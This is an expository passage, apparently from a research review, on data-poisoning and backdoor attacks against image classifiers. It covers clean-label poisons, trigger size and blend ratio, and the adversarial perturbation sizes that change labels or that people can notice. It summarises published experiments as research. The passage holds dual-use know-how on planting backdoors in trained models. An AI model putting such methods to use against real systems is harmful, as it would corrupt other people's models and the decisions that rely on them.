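The attack became much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer. In one example, they used a small network for CIFAR-10, with an aeroplane as the target and a frog as the base image. Before retraining, the poison's features coincided with the aeroplane's. After retraining, the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, and the network still recognised the aeroplane. The perturbation had exploited flaws in the early layers, and retraining corrected them because the poison was labelled "frog". The network could also fit that label by using the frog's original features, which were still in the image.

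To stop the features from separating again, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at a blend ratio of 0.3, before optimising the poison. With 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, about 60% of attacks succeeded in making the network classify a bird as a dog. For aeroplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with the 50 aeroplanes that the network classified correctly but with the lowest confidence. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and was lower at a blend ratio of 0.2.

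In these attacks, retraining moved the bird's features in among those of the dogs and hardly changed the final layer's decision boundary. The 50 base images differed widely, but all carried the same faint bird and the label "dog". To resist the attack, the network would have needed features that separated the bird from all 50 poisons. The overlay thus led the network to learn a shared pattern rather than memorise one example, as it had with a single poison.

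Shafahi and colleagues removed the overlay, the optimisation and the variety of base images in turn, and found that the attack needed all three. A larger network might also have distinguished the bird from the dogs. Their network was only 74.5% accurate on ordinary test images before poisoning, and they retrained it for ten epochs from existing weights.

### Original features compete with the trigger

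A backdoor trigger also competes with the image's original features. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the score of the labelled class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. An image that the network already places in its labelled class with high confidence therefore has little effect on the weights.

In an invented example with two classes, a picture of a bird carries a trigger and keeps its correct label. Its original features alone give "bird" a margin of 4, so p, the probability of "bird", is 98.2% and the push to learn the trigger is 0.018. If a perturbation lowers that margin to −2, p falls to 11.9% and the push grows to 0.88, about 49 times as much. If training continues until the total margin is 5, the trigger has to contribute 1 when the features are intact and 7 when they are perturbed. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger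 to a cat whose own features give "bird" a margin of −6. Only the trigger learned with perturbed features, which contributes 7, changes the answer to "bird".

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with a trigger of 3 by 3 black and white pixels in one corner. When they changed the labels of the poisoned images to the target class, poisoning 75 of the 50,000 training images was enough for the attack to work. But such labels are often plainly wrong, and a simple filter could find some of the images. They trained a small classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones.

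Turner and colleagues then added the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class, so the labels were correct. The attack mostly failed. Even with 1,250 of the class's 5,000 images poisoned, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

To weaken the original features, they perturbed the images before adding the trigger, using PGD on a separate, adversarially trained network with an ℓ2 budget of 300 on the 0 to 255 scale. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this would change each color value by about 5.4. With only 75 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. Without the perturbation, it was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images.

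In a test with aeroplanes as the target class, the attack was more successful with larger perturbations. The same was true for deer, where a generative network moved each image part of the way towards a picture of another class. The attacker uses these perturbations only in training. At test time, the attacker adds only the trigger to an ordinary image, so a larger perturbation can help only by changing what the model has learned.

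The training loss supports this account. Turner and colleagues poisoned 300 pictures of automobiles and tracked their loss over 100,000 training steps. With the trigger, the loss was about the same as for clean images and often much lower. Without it, the loss on the same pictures stayed high throughout. The network had relied on the trigger to fit the pictures and had not learned to recognise the perturbed automobiles. When they poisoned every training image in a class, the network misclassified the whole class whenever the trigger was missing. Training a network on the same perturbed images without a trigger would show how well it can learn them when no easier cue is available.

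PGD worked better than the generative method, especially with large perturbations. Turner and colleagues suggest that the generated images were blurry and had few clear features of any class, while PGD added features of a wrong class that the trigger had to outweigh. In the invented example, if a picture had no useful features, the trigger would contribute 5, which is still too little to overcome the cat's 6.

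Random flips and crops, which are common in training, made a trigger in a single corner almost useless. But when the trigger was in all four corners, flips and crops raised the attack's success rate. These changes also make the learning task harder, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that this made the network rely more on the trigger.

### When the perturbation itself predicts the label

A poisoning attack doesn't need a separate trigger if the network can learn from the perturbation itself. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used PGD to perturb every training image but kept the correct labels. They wanted the trained model to be useless on ordinary images, so lower test accuracy means a more successful attack. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

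| Change to the training images | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
| --- | --- |
| None | 94.6% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.5% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 40.1% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 6.3% |

Doubling the perturbation budget made the attack far more damaging, while random noise of the larger size did little damage. At 8/255, the network was right less than 10% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. PGD had added features of wrong classes to the images, and the network had learned to associate those features with the images' labels. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each perturbed image with the wrong class that the original attack had produced, the images became useful for training again.

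On ImageNet, a consistent link between perturbation and label mattered more than the size of the perturbation. Perturbing each class towards one fixed wrong class reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 3.6% with a budget of 4/255. An untargeted attack with twice that budget reduced it only to 36.6%. Fowl and colleagues think the untargeted attack pushed too many images towards the same few classes, so its features did little to distinguish the labels.

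The attack's success also depends on how many clean images remain. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed only part of the training set, the network did about as well as one trained on the clean part alone. Intact features in the clean images can therefore limit the damage, even when every poisoned image carries a strong misleading signal.

### Faint triggers in correctly labelled images

*Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied the competition between an image's original features and triggers that differ from image to image. WaNet warps each image slightly, and ISSBA uses a neural network to hide a faint pattern in it. Attackers using either method usually change the labels too. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 80% of the images in one class of a 100-class ImageNet subset without changing their labels. Neither attack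 succeeded more than 2.2% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

Strengthening the trigger greatly increased the success rate of WaNet but not of ISSBA. On a ResNet-18, WaNet's success rose from 1.4% at a warping strength of 0.5 to 14.0% at 1, 40.5% at 1.5 and 60.0% at 2. Amplifying ISSBA's pattern eightfold raised its success only to 1.5%. At the highest of these strengths, both attacks left visible defects in the images.

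The attack is difficult partly because a trigger that changes with every image gives the network less of a shared pattern to learn. Zhu and colleagues took the change each method had made to one image and applied it to all the poisoned images, this time also changing the labels. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the success rate was more than 30 percentage points higher than with the varying triggers.

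Zhu and colleagues' own method changes an attribute that people would accept as part of the picture. They gave faces a tall purple hairstyle and repainted ImageNet photographs in the style of an oil painting. The attack succeeded 78–81% of the time on faces and 59–66% on ImageNet, compared with 46–56% and 16–19% for the best of the other clean-label attacks. They attribute the gain to a trigger strong enough to dominate the original features. Repainting a photograph also alters textures that a network might use to recognise the class, so their results don't separate the effect of a stronger trigger from that of weaker original features.

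In the same comparison, the attack of Turner and colleagues did no better than guessing on 20 classes of faces (4.6% success) and on ImageNet (below 1%). It worked on CIFAR-10, with 87% success when the attacker and the victim used the same type of network and 66% when they used different types.

On ImageNet, pretraining may have contributed to the failure. The networks had already learned from the full, clean dataset, so they could use the original features before they saw a trigger. Pretraining also makes another of Zhu and colleagues' results less general than it looks. When they perturbed all the training images by 16/255, the accuracy of a VGG-16 fell only from 86.0% to 76.7%. They took this as evidence that original features are highly effective. Fowl and colleagues lowered accuracy far more in networks trained from scratch, using perturbations half as large, though they generated them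 with a different kind of network. Pretraining can't explain the failure on faces, because Zhu and colleagues trained those networks from scratch too.

### Blend ratio in training and at test

When an attacker can change labels, an image's original features compete less with the added pattern. If a photograph of one person is labeled with another's name, the original features point away from that label, and a very faint pattern may be the best available cue for it. Chen and colleagues blended either a Hello Kitty cartoon or an image of random noise into photographs of faces. They counted a success only if the network gave the attacker's label a probability above 85%. The table shows how often this happened at different blend ratios in training and testing.

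| Pattern | Poisoned images | Ratio in training | Success at test ratio 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hello Kitty | 115 | 0.02 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 115 | 0.05 | 24.2% | 75.4% | – |
| Random | 115 | 0.1 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Random | 115 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Random | 1,154 | 0.1 | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Random | 1,154 | 0.2 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |

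With the cartoon, 115 training images at a ratio of 0.02, which changes no pixel value by more than about 5 levels, were enough for 83.0% success when the test ratio was 0.2. The random pattern reached 97.4% with the same number of images, but it needed a ratio of 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test. At 0.2, people can clearly see the cartoon but have trouble noticing the random pattern, so needing higher ratios doesn't make the random pattern the more conspicuous choice.

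Attack success rose with the test ratio in every row, but a higher training ratio did not always help. When the attacker used the random pattern at a test ratio of 0.1, training at 0.1 worked better than training at 0.2 for all four numbers of poisoned images Chen and colleagues tried. With the cartoon, neither training ratio was consistently better.

One possible explanation is a simple model in which the trigger's contribution to the score equals its blend ratio times a learned weight. If fitting the poisoned images requires a contribution of 7, a network trained at a ratio of 0.1 must learn a weight of 70, while one trained at 0.2 needs only 35. At a test ratio of 0.1, the trigger then contributes 7 in the first network and 3.5 in the second. With few poisoned images, however, training may end before the weight for the fainter trigger grows that large, which would explain why the higher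 training ratio did better with 115 images at test ratios of 0.2 and 0.5.

Turner and colleagues also found that an attacker can train with a faint trigger and use a stronger one later. In training, they added or subtracted 16 levels at the trigger's pixels. When this faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time at test, the full black and white version almost always succeeded.

### How large does the trigger have to be?

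Trigger size can mean the area a trigger covers as well as how much it changes each pixel. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) varied the area in *SoK*, a study of more than 11,000 poisoned models. They placed a square patch on 0.5–2% of the training images and changed those images' labels. The patch's sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, so the largest patch covered only 0.64% of the image.

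The attack's success rate often jumped between the two larger trigger sizes. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, it rose from 40% to more than 90% for a ResNet. In one case, the same increase in size raised the rate for a GoogLeNet from around 10% to more than 80%. For an AlexNet trained on MNIST, the rate stayed near the 10% expected from guessing with the two smaller triggers, but reached up to 80% with the largest. Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size has more influence than the share of poisoned images.

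The jumps may partly reflect how the networks were trained. The networks were pretrained and most of their layers stayed fixed, so they could not learn new features in their early layers for detecting a small patch. In AlexNet, the backdoor failed almost completely until more layers could change. The same patch sizes might produce a smoother rise in networks trained from scratch.

The strength of a patch of a given size can also depend on its color and position. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image barely changes the black background, and it rarely worked, but a white patch there was effective. On Tiny ImageNet, patches in the middle worked much better than patches in the corners, while on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the smaller patches did worse in the middle.

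Chen and colleagues found a similar difference between two pairs of glasses. With 57 poisoned images and a training ratio of 0.2, purple sunglasses gave a success rate of more than 90%, but large black-framed glasses gave only 7.25%. They suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they covered more of the face. The two pairs also differed in colour, so area may not be the only reason.

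A stronger trigger makes the attack more successful only up to a point. Using 300 poisoned pictures of dogs, Turner and colleagues varied how much the trigger changed each of its pixels. The attack's success rose steadily between 16 and 64 levels, then stayed about the same up to 255.

### Can a planted signal be too strong?

A larger budget can't hurt the best possible poisoning attack, just as with attacks on inputs. But a blend ratio or a trigger's brightness is an exact setting rather than an upper limit, so raising it could make the attack less successful even if the attacker searches perfectly.

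*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory in which larger triggers work better. The attacker adds the same trigger η to a random share of the training examples and changes their labels to the target class. The attack counts as successful if the poisoned model's error, on both ordinary and triggered inputs, is at most a constant multiple of a clean model's error on ordinary inputs.

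Errors arise when ordinary and triggered inputs look alike. One bound on these errors depends on the share of ordinary inputs that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's size (‖η‖₂/4) from their class average, measured along the trigger's direction. This share shrinks as the trigger grows. It is smallest in the direction in which ordinary data vary least, so this is the best direction for the trigger.

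If the data follow a normal distribution with variance σ² in that direction, the share falls roughly as

exp(−‖η‖₂² / 32σ²)

A clean model's error falls as some power of the number of training examples, n. For a poisoned model's error to fall as fast, ‖η‖₂² has to grow in proportion to ln n. This growth is slow, so going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples would lengthen the required trigger by only about 22%. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction works in theory. The corners of MNIST images are nearly always black, so they almost meet this condition. Wang and colleagues put a patch in the lower right corner, and a pixel value of 3 was enough for 91% success. On CIFAR-10, where the corners vary, success was 87% at a value of 15 and 99% at 30.

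The theory can't settle whether a trigger can be too strong, because it assumes that ordinary inputs become rarer the further they are from their class average in any direction. The advantage of a large trigger largely follows from that assumption. The theory also models attacks that change the labels, so it leaves out the competition between the trigger and the original features in clean-label attacks. If the trigger points from the target class straight towards the other class, the upper bound on error applies only once the trigger is four times as long as the distance between the two class averages. A shorter trigger could move target-class examples in among ordinary examples of the other class.

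Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, prove that allowing larger perturbations can create a second local optimum for a poisoning attack. The attacker tries to reduce one class's certified radius, the distance within which the classifier's answer provably cannot change. The theorem concerns a linear classifier with a single input, where this radius is the distance to the decision boundary. The attacker may shift each training point of the negative class by up to ε.

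In one example, the negative points lie at 0 and the positive points at 4. With the squared loss that Mehra and colleagues use, the threshold falls halfway between the averages of the two training classes. The table shows what happens to an ordinary negative point at 0 when the attacker shifts all the negative training points.

| Shift | Threshold | Answer for the point at 0 | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
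| −6 | −1 | wrong | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | right | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | right | 2 |
| +2 | 3 | right | 3 |
| +6 | 5, with the classes on opposite sides | wrong | 0 |

When the budget ε is below 4, the one best attack shifts every point left by the full amount. Shifting right makes the classifier more robust, until the negative training points pass the positive ones and the classifier reverses its two sides. So once ε is at least 4 (the gap between the class averages), shifting right by the full amount is a second local optimum. A search that takes small steps will tend to end at the optimum on the side where it starts.

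A larger budget does not make the attacker worse off at either optimum. Mehra and colleagues found that the damage to neural networks kept growing as they raised the ℓ∞ budget on MNIST from 0.1 to 0.3. The direction of the perturbation also mattered a great deal. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, optimised perturbations reduced the average certified radius of one class from 0.52 to 0.06, while a faint overlay within the same budget reduced it only to 0.47.

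An experiment by Turner and colleagues gives the most direct sign that a middle strength can work best. They weakened the original features in pictures of dogs by adding Gaussian noise before adding the trigger. A little noise usually made the attack more successful, but a lot of noise made it ineffective. They argue that light noise makes a picture harder to classify while keeping some of its features, so the network has to learn a trigger that works alongside them. Heavy noise leaves no features to compete with the trigger, so a weak link between trigger and label is enough to fit the training images.

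Another possible explanation is that heavy noise itself became the network's cue for "dog", since only the poisoned dogs carried it. The attack would then fail because the attacker's test images carried the trigger but not the noise. Testing the network on noisy images without the trigger would help to tell the two explanations apart.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. The experiment used one target class and one small network, and it varied the noise rather than the trigger. The reversal in Chen and colleagues' results does concern the trigger, but it depends on a much fainter trigger at test than many attackers would choose. The other experiments on trigger strength found that success rose or levelled off. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, and most used small images.

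A trigger can also be too large to be worth planting. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a trigger covering 5–10% of the input as a deliberately easy test of how readily a training setup learns a backdoor. They argue that a real attacker would gain nothing from such a trigger, because an adversarial patch of similar size can fool an unpoisoned model at test time.

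## When is a perturbation too large to count as an attack?

A perturbation is too large to count as an attack if it changes the right answer. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and the network answers "dog", the network is correct. The usual success rate still counts this answer as an error because it is computed from the original label, so an attack with no size limit can always reach a success rate of 100%.

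A perturbation budget is meant to exclude changes too large to count as an attack. Carlini and colleagues state the underlying assumption that small changes under the chosen norm do not alter the true class. Testing this assumption requires asking people what they see in the perturbed inputs.

### Counting only images that keep their label

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, require that most human annotators give the image the same label before and after the attack. The network must be right before it and wrong after it. These conditions lead to a stricter success rate:

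valid success rate = (inputs right before the attack, wrong after it, with the same human label) / (inputs right before the attack)

The invented figures below show how this rate can fall while the ordinary one rises.

| ℓ∞ size (levels) | Ordinary success rate | Share of fooling images that keep their label | Valid success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 32 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
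| 64 | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| 128 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A perfect attacker who had to fool the model and preserve the human label would never do worse with a larger budget. But for attacks that only raise the loss, the valid rate falls as the budget grows, because the loss doesn't measure whether the picture stays recognisable.

Kurakin and colleagues got results similar to the bottom rows of this table when they attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with perturbations of 2 to 128 levels. Even the smallest FGSM perturbations halved the network's accuracy, which then stayed roughly constant up to 32 levels and fell to almost zero at 128. They attribute the fall to FGSM adding noise in proportion to ε, which at high values makes the image unrecognisable even to people. Their iterative attack on the least likely class caused errors on most images at fairly small sizes, without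 destroying the picture. They judged this by looking at examples, without collecting human labels, so nobody can calculate a valid success rate from their results. They limited their later experiments to 16 levels.

Labels can change at ordinary budgets too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network to a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

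Three raters from the research team are a small sample, and the attack was not responsible for every invalid image. Based on the accuracies Bartoldson and colleagues report, the raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the ones that fool a strong network are probably among the harder ones to label.

The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) describes an experiment in which people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, with an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. Small perturbations computed on ordinary networks hardly affected people. To fool a robust network, an attack often has to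 add features of another class that people can also see. As defences improve, a fixed budget may therefore produce more images whose true label has changed.

### Changes that people see and the model ignores

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when it should change it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. They define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that leads people to put the image x in a different class:

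ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that people give x + δ a different class label

Suppose the smallest change that alters a digit's true label, ε*(x), is 0.25, and a defence guarantees that the network gives the same answer for every change up to 0.3. The network must then misclassify at least one image within that limit.

A better distance measure would not easily solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that fully agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, an image would always be closer to images of its own class than to any others, so copying the label of the nearest known example would classify every image correctly.

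To test real defences, the researchers took 100 MNIST digits and, for each one, looked for the closest training image of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then changed the digit towards that image as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand within the same limits. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

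| ℓ∞ budget | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, edited by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the digits that changed class at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues never agreed with it. These percentages come from few images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

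The clearest case is a defence proven to be at least 87% accurate at a perturbation budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original labels, many of which no longer fit the perturbed examples.

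MNIST budgets are unusually large. At a budget of 0.3, most digits kept their label, although a better attack might have changed more. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. The 99.6% success rate that Liu and colleagues measured at 24/255 may therefore include many images that had changed class.

### Destroying the picture while the answer stays the same

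Some attackers might want a network to recognise something that people can't see, such as an authorised face in what looks like noise. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual aim in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*. They look for an image that is at least a given distance from the original but that the network still puts in the original class. Their basic method reverses the steps of the usual iterative attack, so that the loss falls instead of rising.

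A study reported in October 2025 tested four versions of the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. The attacks used 250 steps and perturbation sizes from 8 to 80 levels. An attack succeeded if Inception v3 kept its answer. All four versions succeeded nearly 100% of the time below 16 levels, but at 80 levels their success rates were about 92%, 87%, 81% and 65%.

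Raising the minimum perturbation size can lower the success rate even with a perfect search, because it leaves the attacker fewer images to choose from. But most of the measured fall came from an imperfect search. At 80 levels, increasing the number of steps to 400 raised the basic method's success rate from 81% to about 97%. Giving past gradients full weight raised both momentum versions to 99%.

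Borji (2022) found the same pattern on MNIST in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. The network's prediction stayed the same on about 75% of images after one step of size 0.9, and on more than 99% after five steps.

The high success rates at small sizes mean little. Nie and colleagues note that the object's main outlines are still visible at 16 levels, so a network that keeps its answer is right. An attack of this kind succeeds only once people can no longer recognise the picture, and neither study tested that with human participants. Borji assumes that human accuracy on the most altered digits is zero. Nie and colleagues use two automatic measures of image similarity, but these would also rate two different photographs of the same kind of dog as very dissimilar, even though the network would be right to call both a dog.

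One of those measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, also casts doubt on the stated perturbation sizes. On Inception v3, it was 7.2 and 6.1 decibels for the two versions that use gradient signs. By the standard formula, these ratios correspond to typical changes of 111 and 126 levels per value, which is impossible if no value moved by more than 80. Either the perturbations were larger than stated, or Nie and colleagues computed the ratio on a different scale.

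The images worked almost exclusively on the network they were made for. At large perturbation sizes, other networks gave the original answer less than 5% of the time. Nie and colleagues suggest using this to hide information in what looks like noise, so that only one network can read it.

### At what size do people notice?

A perturbation may be too large to count as an attack if people can see that the image has been altered, even if its correct label stays the same. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, the original and one at each perturbation size of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted a majority from 4/255 upwards and more than 80%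 at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that a perturbation of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as a successful attack.

Attackers don't need perturbations that large against an undefended network. At 1/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 0.15% of the bird images correctly. Size matters more against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 34.6% without an attack to 27.8% at 1/255 and 4.6% at 8/255. The attacks therefore succeeded on about 20% and 87% of the images it had classified correctly. If people noticed perturbations made for this network at the rates in the survey, at most about 17% of attacks at 8/255 would succeed unnoticed, slightly fewer than at 1/255. The best size for an attacker who must also avoid being noticed may lie between these two.

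Other recent studies found people less observant.

| Study | Images | ℓ∞ size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) | Faces | 4/255 | Chance level |
| Same study | Faces | 8/255 | 60.8% of judgements correct |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) | Attacks on models that take images and text | 8/255 | People flagged 27.4% of altered images |
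| Same study | Same attack | 16/255 | People flagged 42% of altered images |

The differences probably come partly from the task. Redgrave and Czajka showed their participants examples of altered images first, and each bird appeared in five versions, which makes comparison easier. The type of perturbation also matters, because perturbations with the same ℓ∞ limit can differ greatly in how visible they are. In a second test in the 2026 study, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. These percentages aren't detection rates, because all 40 images were altered and participants had to pick exactly 20.

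People can notice attacks that have no norm limit, even when the changes are meant to look natural. Fazlija and colleagues tested six such attacks, which recolour images or rework them with an image generator on the theory that people overlook natural-looking changes. In ratings from 346 people, none of the six produced images that passed as unmodified.

### Does an attack have to be small?

Researchers disagree about whether perturbation size matters to a real attacker. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argue that perturbations generally have to be small even if no person looks at the image, because larger ones are easier for a machine to detect. They count an attack as effective only if the network misclassifies the image and a detector fails to flag it. By this measure, the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 peaked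 at about 13% and fell as the attack became stronger.

Attacks can be very simple to detect. An ordinary MNIST digit is usually one connected white region, but one early attack leaves stray white dots. Counting the white regions was enough to rank an attacked digit as more suspicious than a clean one 97% of the time.

The strength of this argument depends on what the attacker knows. Miller and colleagues think an attacker is less likely to know the detector than the classifier, but Carlini and colleagues insist that tests should assume the attacker knows the whole defence. An attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that fools both it and the classifier, so the peak at 13% applies only when the attacker makes the attack stronger without trying to evade the detector.

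In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need to make an altered input indistinguishable from the original. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate obvious cropping. Spammers build images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it.

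Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer or be easier to deny, but they argue that an attacker who can't manage an invisible change will use a visible one. Redgrave and Czajka give the best reason to worry more about faint changes: a human operator may spot a heavily altered image and work out why the system failed, though this helps only if someone is watching.

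Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether a perturbation changes the correct label from whether people can see it. A stop sign covered in stickers is plainly altered but still means "stop", so making a network misread it is a valid attack despite the size of the change. Some of the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues rejected are within the standard budget but clearly show the wrong animal, so they are not valid attacks. How visible an attack can be depends on who or what checks the input. At an entrance with both face recognition and a guard, Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker to choose a good prosthetic disguise, which changes far more of the face than adversarial glasses but can fool the guard too.
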